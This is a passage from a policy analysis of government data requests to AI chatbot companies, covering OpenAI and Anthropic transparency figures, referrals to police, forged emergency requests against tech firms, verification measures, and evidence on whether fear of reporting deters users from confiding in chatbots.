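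The table gives both companies' half-yearly counts. In each cell, the first number counts requests received and the second counts requests that led the company to hand over data. Non-content requests are mostly subpoenas, and content requests are mostly search warrants. The table leaves out OpenAI's figures for the first half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it gives only the requests OpenAI received, which are the headline numbers on the company's transparency page.

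| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, January–June 2024 | 29 / 18 | 8 / 6 | 0 / 0 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 / 43 | 13 / 10 | 1 / 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 / 146 | 75 / 62 | 10 / 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 / – | 146 / – | 28 / – |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 / 7 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

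OpenAI received 37 requests in the first half of 2024 and 71 in the second half. In the first half of 2026 it received 794, about eleven times that second figure. User growth can't explain most of the increase. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by half, from about 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, while requests rose to more than two and a half times their previous level between the last two periods in the table. The figures fit Pfefferkorn's October 2025 prediction that agencies would follow each other once word got out that OpenAI could supply data.

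OpenAI's totals are still small for a company of its size. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* lists 27,412 law enforcement requests about consumer services such as Outlook and Xbox in the second half of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 309. Meta received 374,516 requests in the first half of 2025, according to a chart on Voronoi, a site for data graphics.

When OpenAI gives police data, it is more likely than Microsoft to include what users wrote. Of the 209 requests that got data from OpenAI in the second half of 2025, 62 produced content, or 30%. At Microsoft the share was about 8%. Some of the gap may come from who is asking, since four-fifths of Microsoft's requests came from outside the United States. It could also be that police often want email accounts to identify their owners, but want ChatGPT accounts mainly for the conversations.

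Press coverage has understated the number of people affected. TechSpot reported that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure counts only accounts whose content was disclosed. OpenAI also disclosed non-content data from 307 accounts. The total could be as high as 392, about three times as many as a year earlier, though it would be lower if police got both kinds of data about some accounts.

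The same figures limit how broad any one warrant could have been. The 62 successful content requests covered 84 accounts. If 61 of them covered one account each, the last covered 23, which is the most any single request could have covered unless several requests named the same accounts and OpenAI counted those only once. So OpenAI almost certainly didn't give police the chats of hundreds of people who had typed some phrase. A request for names alone could have been broader, because by the same calculation one non-content request could have covered 162 accounts.

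The number of accounts disclosed is a poor measure of how much police learned from each one. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, academics and civil-society organisations. One speaker pointed out that an AI tool connected to a user's email, workplace messages or browser may have access to private correspondence, screenshots and login details. Police can get only what the company keeps and can link to a user. If companies keep more of this material, one disclosed account in 2027 could reveal far more than one did in 2024.

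The tables don't include conversations that police get by searching phones directly. They also leave out the 20 million conversations that a court ordered OpenAI to give opposing lawyers in the copyright case, because those lawyers don't work for a government. National security demands appear separately, in ranges set by US law. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 of them for the second half of 2025, so a reader can't tell whether it received none or more than 200.

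### Anthropic's much smaller numbers

Anthropic reported no requests of any kind for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 22 and supplied data for nine. It supplied data for both content requests but only seven of the 20 non-content requests. That 35% rate compares with 65% at OpenAI, but 20 requests are too few to show that Anthropic is stricter. Anthropic does say that it rejects overly broad or vague demands and tries to send agencies to its business customers, who may hold the same records.

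Anthropic also counts preservation requests, which OpenAI's tables leave out. In those six months it received seven, covering 29 accounts, and two content requests, covering eight accounts. Police therefore had Anthropic freeze the data of more people than they obtained chats from, though warrants for some of the frozen data presumably came later. Anthropic's transparency page, last updated in July 2026, lists government-request reports only up to the end of 2025.

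### Why nine emergency requests produced nothing

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests. If emergency requests succeeded as often as non-content requests, the probability of one or fewer successes in ten would be less than one in a thousand, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But ten requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since one success in ten is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

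OpenAI doesn't explain the nine failures. It may have applied its own test strictly, because it promises to disclose data only when it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, has published examples of a strict test in practice. It refused an emergency request from the FBI about a user who had posted a threat to kill Zionists, because the threat was general and named no target, date, place or means. It also refused an FBI request about a user who idolised the Columbine school shooters and wrote of possibly carrying out a school shooting, because it saw too little evidence of immediate danger.

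The second refusal is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's current criteria for referrals, which don't require a user to mention a target, means or timing. A reviewer at OpenAI might now report that Tumblr user without being asked. If OpenAI's staff apply a stricter standard to police requests than to conversations they flag themselves, an officer could learn more by waiting for OpenAI to call than by contacting the company.

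The requests may also have been flawed. Microsoft says it may reject legal demands that name the wrong company, lack a signature, contain wrong dates or ask for too much, and an officer filling in a form late at night probably makes such mistakes more often. Some of the nine could have come from impostors, and OpenAI would have been right to refuse those.

A request may also have failed because the company had nothing to hand over. A mother might tell police that her missing son talks to ChatGPT but give them an email address he never used for it, or he might have deleted the chats two months ago. Microsoft counts these cases separately from refusals. It rejected 20.6% of its consumer requests and found no data for another 13%, so nearly four in ten of the unsuccessful requests failed because it had no data.

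An emergency can also end before the company replies. If the police found the person, they may have dropped the request. If they got a warrant in time, OpenAI's disclosure would appear in the content column.

The 1-in-10 figure therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI screens requests carefully. If eight of the other nine requests concerned accounts that didn't exist, OpenAI granted one of the two requests for real accounts. Splitting the nine the way Microsoft does would take OpenAI a few minutes.

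OpenAI's definition of these requests also changed slightly, from "emergency requests" in the report for late 2024 to "formal emergency requests" in the one for late 2025. A phone call from an officer may therefore not count, so the true number of urgent approaches may be higher than the published figure.

Emergency requests made up only 3.5% of the requests OpenAI received in the first half of 2026. They made up about 12% at Meta in the first half of 2025, some 46,000 requests, and 13% at Tumblr in the first half of 2024. At Meta's share, OpenAI would have had nearly 100 emergency requests to decide on instead of 28. Police don't yet seem to think of ChatGPT when someone is in danger, perhaps because, unlike Meta's services, it doesn't show whom a missing person has been talking to. Meta supplied data for about 79% of the requests it received, but that rate includes subpoenas and warrants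 as well as emergencies, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's rate of one in ten for emergencies.

### More than 200 referrals

These tables count only government requests, so they leave out referrals, which companies make without being asked. In August 2026, TechSpot wrote that OpenAI had not said how often it reported users. According to Rijo, OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter.

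That is a little over two referrals a day, or about one for every six million weekly users. The number is large compared with the requests OpenAI receives from police. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in the previous six months, or about 14 a quarter, so it contacted police roughly 14 times as often as they contacted it in an emergency. Requests for content averaged about 73 a quarter. Unless those nearly tripled over the summer, OpenAI now contacts police about users' chats more often than police bring it a warrant for them.

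The comparison is rough because a warrant can yield a whole account, while a referral may contain a handful of messages. A referral can also lead to a warrant, so the same person may appear in both counts. Still, at OpenAI, the rules on referrals affect many more people than the rules on the emergency exception. A strict court-order rule would end referrals, the channel the company uses most in cases involving violence.

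Two hundred referrals are few compared with the amount of violence in the world. At the global murder rate of about five per 100,000 people a year, 1.2 billion people would commit around 15,000 killings in three months. ChatGPT's users are probably less violent than average, but even if they killed at a tenth of that rate and every referral concerned someone who would have killed, OpenAI would have reported only about 13% of the killers.

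OpenAI says its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". To support this, it linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farm worker and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach that appears to be Darren Zhou's. Police arrested Zhou in May and the farm worker in June, so neither referral was made in the third quarter. OpenAI gave no example from the more than 200 referrals it was announcing.

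Rijo points out that OpenAI also gave no figure for any earlier quarter. The company had loosened its criteria by February 2026, and an earlier figure would help show how much difference that made. Twenty referrals in the third quarter of 2025 would suggest a large effect, and 180 a small one. OpenAI hasn't said which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a named victim, or how many led to an arrest. It is also unclear what counts as one referral. If staff told both the FBI and the Canadian police about the same user, they might have counted that once or twice.

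### Child-abuse reports

Companies send far more reports where the law requires them. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, an increase of 69% to about 700 a day. Anthropic sent 15,079 in the same six months of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI sends roughly 300 child-abuse reports for every referral about violence.

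These figures count reports, not offenders. OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user, or about one image that turns up in several places, and that it files extra reports when it learns more about a serious case.

Anthropic's breakdown shows why the numbers can be so high. Of its reports, 12,614, or 84%, came from hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. (The three categories add up to 254 fewer than Anthropic's total.)

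Those 193 are the fairest comparison with referrals about violence, because in both cases someone has to work out from the conversation what a person is doing or is about to do. They come to around 100 a quarter, which is closer to OpenAI's 200 referrals than to its 126,597 reports. Most of the reports come from recognising files, which computers do well, but there is no catalogue of known murder plans to compare a conversation with.

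A duty to report violent threats could produce more than a few hundred reports, because companies facing fines would report more. The child-abuse figures can't be used to predict how many.

### What the published figures leave out

Other companies already publish several of the numbers that are missing from OpenAI's half-yearly reports.

| Missing figure | What it would show | Who publishes something similar |
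| --- | --- | --- |
| Why a request produced no data | Whether OpenAI is strict or simply had nothing | Microsoft counts rejections and "no data found" separately |
| Preservation requests | How many accounts police freeze before going to a judge | Anthropic |
| Secrecy orders | How many users OpenAI was forbidden to tell | Microsoft |
| Requests by country | Which governments ask, and which succeed | Automattic, for Tumblr |

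Response times are also missing, and in a kidnapping they matter as much as the decision whether to disclose. Automattic's *Government information requests*, which covers the second half of 2025, reports the median hours to a first reply and to a substantive one for requests from EU governments. The substantive reply takes much longer, partly because the company and the agency often go back and forth first. OpenAI could publish the same figures for emergency requests. Its separate *Transparency Report 2025* for the EU should supply some of the missing country figures, because the Digital Services Act requires companies to count the orders from each member state's authorities.

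The number of secrecy orders OpenAI receives would help show how often it can keep its promise to tell users about requests. Microsoft received 1,823 secrecy orders in the second half of 2025, attached to 32% of its US legal demands. Federal agencies obtained 1,473 of them. If OpenAI's share is similar, about a third of the users whose data US authorities demand can't object until the order expires. OpenAI doesn't report how many users it notified, how many it didn't notify for other reasons, or how many forged requests it caught.

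The most serious gap in the published figures is the lack of data on errors in referrals. Anthropic's figures on banned accounts show what such data could look like. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one in ten of those appealed. That isn't the error rate for all bans, since people who know they deserved a ban rarely appeal, and others don't take the trouble. But the reversals do show that mistakes number in the tens of thousands. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for referrals, because the people reported can't appeal and may not know they were reported. Anthropic's transparency page gives no count of referrals about violence.

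OpenAI would need the police to tell it how each case ended, and some forces won't. But with 200 referrals a quarter, one employee could call every agency three months after each referral and ask whether officers found a danger, found someone who needed help, found nothing, or never investigated. Canada's Bill C-34 wouldn't require this.

### The count that Congress receives

Section 2702(d) of the Stored Communications Act requires the Attorney General to report each year on emergency disclosures. The report gives some information about errors because it covers investigations that closed without charges, which would include many of the false alarms.

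But the statute only requires the Attorney General to send the report to the House and Senate judiciary committees, not to publish it. The report would also contain little about chatbots. The law doesn't require a breakdown by company, so ChatGPT accounts would be counted together with email and social media accounts. It also doesn't separate disclosures made in response to an FBI agent's emergency request from those a company made to the FBI unprompted. If courts decide that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, OpenAI's referrals might drop out of the count. Congress could fix most of this with a short amendment requiring the report to be published, to list companies by name and to count referrals separately.

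### The Community Safety Report

The first edition of OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, OpenAI has committed to explaining how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence, describing new safeguards and policy changes, and reporting how well its safeguards work.

OpenAI's most valuable commitment is to report on effectiveness, because it can't honestly do that without some information about what happened after referrals. But it has promised only "meaningful findings", and it decides what counts as meaningful. It hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans for violence, the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically or the number of referrals in each country.

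Another problem is that the first report starts in July 2026, months after OpenAI loosened its criteria, so readers won't be able to compare referrals before and after the change. OpenAI presumably has the earlier numbers. If the report included quarterly referral counts back to the start of 2025, along with how many the police found to be false alarms, the public would learn more about the referral policy from it than from everything OpenAI has published on the subject so far.

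## Forged and misused emergency requests

People posing as police have tricked several large companies into handing over users' data. Emergency requests suit this fraud because they are handled quickly, no judge reviews them, and the company must decide largely on whether the sender seems to be an officer. Companies have often accepted a police email address as proof, but criminals steal police email accounts and sell access to them.

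An emergency request also puts pressure on the employee who reads it, because stopping to check might delay a rescue. The FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), a notice to companies, describes forged requests claiming that someone would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered immediately.

### Companies that impostors have deceived

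In mid-2021 Apple and Meta gave hackers some users' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, according to Claims Journal's *Apple and Meta Gave User Data to Hackers Who Used Forged Legal Requests* (2022), which reprints a Bloomberg story. The hackers had apparently sent forged emergency requests from hacked police email accounts in several countries. Some requests carried forged signatures of real or invented officers. People involved in the investigation said the hackers used the data for harassment, but probably mainly for fraud. Journalists made the incident public about nine months later. Meta said it had blocked the compromised accounts and was working with law enforcement.

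Discord, a messaging service, was also deceived. It checked that the request came from a genuine police account, but learned later that a hacker was using the account. According to another Bloomberg report, which the privacy association IAPP summarises, forged requests also deceived Google and Twitter, and criminals used the data they obtained to break into accounts and to extort women and minors, sometimes for sexually explicit material.

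By 2024, criminals were selling forged requests as a service. KrebsOnSecurity (2024), a cybersecurity news site, reported that one seller charged between $1,000 and $3,000 for each successful request and offered refunds for failures. The FBI issued its notice that November because it had seen more criminals advertising stolen government email accounts and help with fake requests. Some companies caught the fakes. PayPal refused one about a supposed child-trafficking investigation, although it included a case number and cited a law.

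In September 2025 a criminal group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed to have got into Google's online portal for police requests and an FBI background-check system. The group posted four screenshots that seemed to come from a federal background-check service (Dissent, 2025, *Hackers claim access to law enforcement portals*). Google confirmed that someone had created a fake account on its portal (Paganini, 2025, *Cybercrime group accessed Google Law Enforcement Request System (LERS)*). The company disabled the account and said nobody had used it to request or see any data (SC Media, *Fraudulent Google law enforcement portal account deactivated*). The FBI did not confirm the claim about its own system.

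In September 2026, Revolut, a British financial company with more than 80 million customers, gave away customers' data in response to a fraudulent request. International Cyber Digest's *Revolut gave away customers' data* (2026) reports that the request came from a real government domain and passed the automatic checks for forged sender addresses. Those checks can confirm which organisation's system sent an email, but not who wrote it.

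Revolut gave passport copies, verification selfies, bank statements and transaction histories to fraudsters using a government email account. Martin (2026), in *Revolut handed customer data to fraudsters using government email account*, reports that the fraudsters seem to have chosen wealthy customers, many of them in the cryptocurrency business. They posted some of the data on Telegram and said they wanted money to keep the rest private. Revolut blocked the email address, alerted the agency and regulators, and told the affected customers, but it didn't explain how it had discovered the fraud.

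There is no public case of an AI company giving a user's chats to an impostor. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one emergency request in the second half of 2025, so there have been few chances so far for this to happen there through emergency requests. But the Apple and Meta disclosures show that a successful forgery can stay secret for a long time.

### What an impostor could do with a chat log

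Suppose a woman has left a violent husband and has spent a month asking a chatbot about shelters, a custody hearing and a new school for her son. If the husband convinced the company that he was a detective searching for her, he might learn roughly where she is from the account details. He could find out from the chats which school to wait outside, and he would also learn what she plans to say at the hearing.

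According to the technology news site 404 Media, Verizon gave a stalker his victim's address and phone logs after he posed as police, even though he wrote from an ordinary ProtonMail account. He threatened the victim and then drove, armed with a knife, to where he thought the victim lived.

A blackmailer would want the chats themselves. Someone who confides an affair or an illness to a chatbot may also mention who must never find out, and the blackmailer then knows whom to threaten to tell. The user can't replace an exposed secret the way a bank customer can replace a stolen card. A shocking message would be useful to a blackmailer whether it was a confession or part of a short story, because it would be embarrassing either way.

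### Emergencies that the FBI invented

Checking that the sender is really a police officer doesn't help if the officer is lying. The best-documented American example concerns the FBI and telephone records. *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010) describes to Congress what his office, the department's internal watchdog, found.

Between March 2003 and November 2006, one FBI counterterrorism unit sent three phone companies at least 722 "exigent letters" asking for records on more than 2,000 numbers. Most of the letters cited urgent circumstances and stated that the FBI had already sent subpoenas to prosecutors for processing. Often there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena.

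The phone companies had employees working in the FBI unit's offices, with access to their companies' databases. A senior FBI official said it was like "having the ATM in your living room". FBI staff asked these employees for records by email, by phone, in person and on post-it notes, covering at least 3,500 phone numbers. Sometimes the employees let FBI staff look at their screens. They also drafted some of the exigent letters for the FBI to sign.

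In two investigations of leaks to the press, the FBI obtained reporters' calling records without the required approvals. It kept one set in a database for more than three years.

Fine acknowledged that the unit was under great pressure after the September 11 attacks and that some of the letters concerned serious terrorist threats, but he still found people at every level of the FBI partly responsible. FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 and did not stop them. In 2006, after the Inspector General started asking questions, the FBI tried to justify earlier requests by issuing new legal demands, though the law didn't allow it to issue them retroactively.

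The FBI stopped using the letters only after the Inspector General's first report in March 2007. It then trained its staff, moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices and deleted the records for nearly 20% of the numbers involved. The Inspector General considered these corrections reasonable.

The phone companies could have ended the practice much earlier by refusing new requests until the promised subpoenas arrived, but working alongside the agents every day made it harder to refuse. OpenAI's planned direct line to the RCMP carries a milder version of this risk. It makes sense for urgent referrals, but officers who get to know OpenAI's staff may start using it to ask for data. OpenAI should send any such request through its normal process, even if it trusts the officer.

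Customers have little chance of exposing false emergencies in court. In *Alexander v. Verizon Wireless Services* (2017), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a customer's lawsuit against Verizon, which had given his records to a detective who had certified an emergency on a form. The law protected Verizon because it had relied on the form in good faith. This protection is probably fair to Verizon, but it leaves the company little legal reason to question an officer's claim.

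### Checking who is asking

In 2022 many security experts considered forged emergency requests a fundamentally unfixable problem, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Since then, companies have at least made forgery harder.

OpenAI receives government requests through a portal owned by Kodex, a company that former FBI agent Matt Donahue founded in 2021. Officers have to register, and Kodex scores them on their history of valid requests, so an unknown officer with an urgent story looks riskier than a detective who has sent proper warrants for years. About 60 technology companies used Kodex by late 2024, so an impostor caught by one company can't simply try the next. Kodex suspended nearly 4,000 law enforcement users in a year, 460 of them from US agencies.

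This works less well against a criminal who takes over an established officer's account, because he inherits the officer's good record. Hackers have targeted police accounts on Kodex for this reason, or at least for the access. 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* describes screenshots from a compromised account, including a page for creating requests to Meta, LinkedIn, Discord, Snapchat, Roblox and others. Donahue says getting an account doesn't mean the user can send anything. But when many companies rely on one portal, a single mistake there can affect all of them.

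Relying on one portal is also a problem when it goes down. On 1 October 2025, the website, portal and some of the email of Kodex, whose service is meant to catch forged legal requests, were unavailable for nearly four hours. Briefly's *Kodex outage blamed on AWS social engineering attack* quotes Kodex as saying that the company where it registers its web address had wrongly frozen the address after receiving a fraudulent legal order. Kodex said that nobody had breached its systems or seen customer data. OpenAI's published policy lists no other route for police to use if the portal fails during an emergency such as a kidnapping.

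A phone call to the agency is a simpler check. The FBI advises companies with doubts to contact both the sender and the authority the sender claims to represent. Apple's guidelines allow the company to contact the officer's supervisor. If the employee looks up the number instead of using one given in the request, a call will catch most criminals who control only an email account. It may also catch some dishonest officers, since a supervisor would have to back up the story. But the agency might be a small police station with nobody at the desk at 3 a.m., or a foreign force whose language no one at the company speaks.

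Referrals avoid this problem almost entirely because the company chooses whom to contact. A company could do the same for emergency requests by always sending the data to the agency's known duty desk, regardless of who asked for it. A hacker using an officer's email account would then get nothing, and a real request would take a few minutes longer.

Digital signatures could make the check faster. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. In 2021 US senators introduced the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act, which would have had courts sign certain orders this way. The bill, which didn't pass, would have helped companies recognise fake court orders, which criminals also sell, but not fake emergency requests, because those involve no court.

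Congress or the states could give officers their own signing keys. A forger with a stolen email password would then also need the officer's key, which would be harder to steal if it were on a physical device. But companies deal with tens of thousands of agencies around the world, and many of them handle much simpler security badly. Donahue said that in nine months he had alerted the US government's cybersecurity agency more than a dozen times to hacked government email addresses that it didn't know about. A signature also proves only who sent the request, so it wouldn't have stopped the exigent letters, which real FBI staff signed.

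### Limiting the damage

Some forged requests will get through, so it matters how much data a company holds and how much it hands over. Apple and Meta gave out basic account details, while Revolut gave out copies of passports. One affected Revolut customer, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, complained that shortly before the breach the company had told him to supply a lot of data or lose his account.

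To find a missing teenager, the police might need only last night's chat and the latest IP address. If the request were forged, disclosing only those would keep most of the user's secrets from a blackmailer, but the IP address might be all a stalker wanted.

Telling a user after their data has been disclosed can reveal a forgery that everyone else missed. If the notice names the agency, the user can call it and ask whether the request was real. Trujillo (2026), a lawyer at EFF, quotes Google's promise to email users before it gives their data to a government agency. OpenAI makes a similar promise with an exception for emergencies, and it is unclear whether the company tells users later when it uses that exception.

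OpenAI should notify the user within a few days of every emergency disclosure unless the agency shows a good reason to wait. A notice might give a woman hiding from her husband time to move. It wouldn't help someone whose stalker arrives the same night, and if a thief controls the account, the company needs another way to reach the real owner.

Requiring police to justify an emergency to a judge afterwards, as California does, mainly deters real officers. An FBI unit that sent 722 letters would probably have sent far fewer if it had been required to explain them to a judge. An impostor won't file anything, but the company may not notice, because California's law doesn't require the agency to send it proof of filing. If the law did, a company that had received no proof after a week could call the agency and discover a forgery. It could also stop answering requests from officers who never file.

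### The two possible mistakes

A company may let someone die by refusing a real emergency request, or lead a stalker to his victim by obeying a forged one. Nobody publishes good figures on how often either happens. The best available figure is from Kodex, which told KrebsOnSecurity in 2024 that it had processed 1,597 emergency requests in 12 months, of which 485, about 30%, had failed a second check. Some of the failed requests probably came from real officers who hadn't completed the process properly, and some forged requests may have passed. At that rate, about eight of the 28 emergency requests OpenAI received in the first half of 2026 would have failed.

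If a company received the same mix but couldn't tell the requests apart, and answered them all, it would answer 2.3 real requests for every fake. This would do more good than harm unless the average fake did at least 2.3 times as much harm as the average real request did good. The average fake might do that much harm. Many real requests save nobody, because the missing person comes home or the police find them another way. Someone who pays $1,000 for a fake request has chosen a particular victim and expects to get something from it.

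Answering emergency requests does have benefits, though. Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* gives the example of an emergency request that Colombian police made in June 2022 about a potential terrorist attack. Meta supplied some data in response. Meta chose the examples, and even a complete list wouldn't show what would have happened without the data.

The company can usually also check a request before sending any data. Suppose the check takes 20 minutes and that, without the data, the victim would die sometime in the next 24 hours, with every moment equally likely. About 1.4% of the victims whom the data could have saved would die during the delay, but the check would catch most fakes. If the victim had only an hour, that share would rise to a third, and a company might reasonably send the location immediately and call the agency afterwards. It should withhold the rest of the account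 until someone at the agency confirms the request.

Spending twenty minutes on each request takes a lot of staff time at some companies. Verizon received more than 36,000 emergency requests in the second half of 2023, or nearly 200 a day. OpenAI received about one a week in the first half of 2026, so it can call the agency every time. It should work out how to keep doing so before police start asking for chats as often as they ask for phone records.

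## Whether people hold back when they know they may be reported

Any estimate of how many dangerous users a company can report assumes that people will keep writing to chatbots as freely as they do now. Diab expects that fear of a police report would make those conversations "inevitably change — or no longer take place".

The risk of being reported makes users hold back only if they know that the company reports people and think it might report them. If they then keep quiet or leave, the chatbot can't calm them down or suggest a crisis line, and the company sees no warning signs.

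If users hold back because they may be reported, the company sees fewer warning signs. This is a weak reason to forbid referrals, because a company that reports some users can hardly give the police fewer warnings than one that reports nobody. The loss matters more in choosing between a narrow threshold for reporting and a broad one. A company that reports everyone who sounds angry may scare off a man who would otherwise have named a target and a date.

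The bigger worry is that people who hold back lose help that a conversation might have given them. OpenAI now makes about 800 referrals a year. If one in twenty prevents a killing, which is a generous assumption, they save 40 lives a year. Suppose also that a million users a year have violent thoughts that a conversation might defuse, and that a tenth of them keep quiet because they fear the police. Reporting would then lead to more deaths than it prevented if talking to the chatbot would have stopped more than one in 2,500 of those who kept quiet from killing someone. Nobody knows whether chatbots prevent violence at anything like that rate.

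The numbers are more worrying for suicide. OpenAI's estimated rate implies that about 1.8 million of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Reporting would do net harm if fear of a police visit silenced 1% of them and the chatbot would have kept alive more than one in 450 of the people silenced. OpenAI's stated policy is to call the police about harm to others, not self-harm, but a suicidal user may not know that.

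It is just as hard to say how many attacks reports prevent. California lets judges temporarily take guns away from people who seem dangerous, usually after someone has reported them. *Red Flag Laws May Have Helped Prevent Dozens of Mass Shootings* (Mother Jones, 2022) describes a University of California, Davis, study of 201 of these cases from 2016 onwards. In 58 of them the person had threatened a mass shooting, and none of the 58 later committed one. But few people who threaten a mass shooting carry it out, so most of the 58 would probably not have done so anyway.

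### Therapists who have to warn

The closest evidence on whether reporting backfires comes from therapy. After the *Tarasoff* ruling, most US states either required or allowed therapists to warn potential victims of violent patients. Because the states did so in different years, the economist Griffin Edwards could compare each state's homicide rate before and after its law while adjusting for national trends. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards 2014) found that a mandatory duty to warn raised the homicide rate by 5%, or about 0.4 killings per 100,000 people.

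An earlier version, in Edwards's dissertation *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), covers 1981 to 2003 and controls for factors including income, unemployment, drugs, police spending and other crime. The effect was about seven percentage points larger for killings by people the victim knew, which fits the theory, since the duty applies to threats against identifiable people. The laws had almost no detectable effect on manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery, so a general rise in crime alone probably doesn't explain the result.

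Therapists also reported that patients were holding back. Edwards cites a 1978 survey by Wise in which a quarter of therapists noticed more reluctance to discuss violent thoughts, and a 1993 study by Rosenhan and colleagues in which 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. Edwards concedes that therapists had a reason to exaggerate, because the duty exposed them to lawsuits.

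The 5% figure looks too high. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental-health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share is similar, killings by these people would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. The laws could also have kept other violent people out of treatment, but a 5% rise would still be a very large effect for a rule that comes up in few therapy sessions.

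The method has problems too. Economists have since shown that such comparisons can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years, because early adopters become the comparison group for late ones. Classifying the laws also takes judgment. The dissertation lists Iowa as having no duty to warn and Virginia as having rejected one, while *The Tarasoff Rule*, a review of state laws, counts both among the states with a duty. There doesn't seem to be a published replication or detailed critique of the finding.

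Edwards found no significant effect in states that allow therapists to warn but don't require it, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a harmful effect. OpenAI's current position resembles that of a therapist in one of those states, while a binding duty to report would resemble the mandatory laws.

The study applies only loosely to chatbots. Therapists knew about the duty and had good reason to explain it to patients, whereas a chatbot company may mention its policy only in a blog post. Losing treatment by a trained therapist also probably does more harm than losing a chatbot.

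Edwards also can't tell whether patients held back or therapists avoided risky patients for fear of being sued. If therapists' avoidance caused most of the harm, the lesson for chatbots is mainly about bans. A company that fears lawsuits may close the accounts of its most troubled users, who then lose the chatbot's help whether or not anyone calls the police.

### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

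In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how much internet data the US National Security Agency was collecting. Penney, in *Chilling Effects*, used the disclosures to test whether people avoid sensitive topics when they think the government is watching. He examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as car bombs and the Taliban, according to The Washington Times (2016). He fitted one trend line to the period before June 2013 and another to the period after, and measured the gap between them at that point. Views dropped by more than 30%, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017). Views of a comparison group of articles about US security forces fell much less, according to AzVision.

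The fall continued after the initial shock, though Motherboard noted that many other things can change what people read online. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures and made the later drop look larger.

The effect on Google searches was much smaller. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries, which independent raters had scored for sensitivity. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reported that US searches for terms likely to interest the government, such as "dirty bomb", fell by about 5%. Silicon Republic reported that some of those searches may have moved to search engines that don't track users.

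Their results for personal topics are more relevant to chatbots. Americans did not cut back on personally embarrassing searches, such as "escorts" or "gender reassignment", although people in other countries did, according to Priceonomics. Confiding in a chatbot about a marriage or a drinking problem is more like those searches than like looking up bombs. So the American data suggests that intimate conversations would mostly continue, though the foreign data suggests that some would stop.

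People also vary in how much they react to surveillance. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 71% believed the government was monitoring Muslims' internet use, but 89% said they had not changed their own. Some may have had no practical alternative, or may have been unwilling to tell a pollster that they had changed their habits.

Both 2013 studies measured curiosity, which people can easily give up. A person in crisis has a stronger reason to keep typing, but also more to lose if an officer reads what they wrote. Neither study can show whether anyone dangerous changed their behaviour. If a student stops reading about the Taliban, free inquiry suffers, but there is no obvious effect on the number of attacks.

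### What chatbot users know

Many users don't know that the police can get their chats. DuckDuckGo, a search company that also sells private access to chatbots, surveyed 1,944 US adults in June 2026. According to its *Survey*, only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena chats, and 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people close to them or from a doctor or therapist. In a poll by the law firm Kolmogorov Law, reported by KVIA, half of AI users didn't know that a court could obtain their chats as evidence. Both sponsors gain when people worry about chatbot privacy, and neither seems to have asked whether users know that a company may report them on its own initiative.

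Users can find out little about what would get them reported. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, analysed 27 public documents from six major US AI companies. None of the companies disclosed which specific facts lead to a referral, or whether it tells the user afterwards. A vague policy can silence people it was never meant to cover. For example, a widow who wants to write that she could kill her husband's surgeon can't check whether that would get her reported, so she may not write it.

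News of arrests may frighten people more than any policy document does. Cheon and colleagues describe a Florida woman who told Claude in September 2026 that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic contacted the authorities, and police arrested her on a charge of making written threats.

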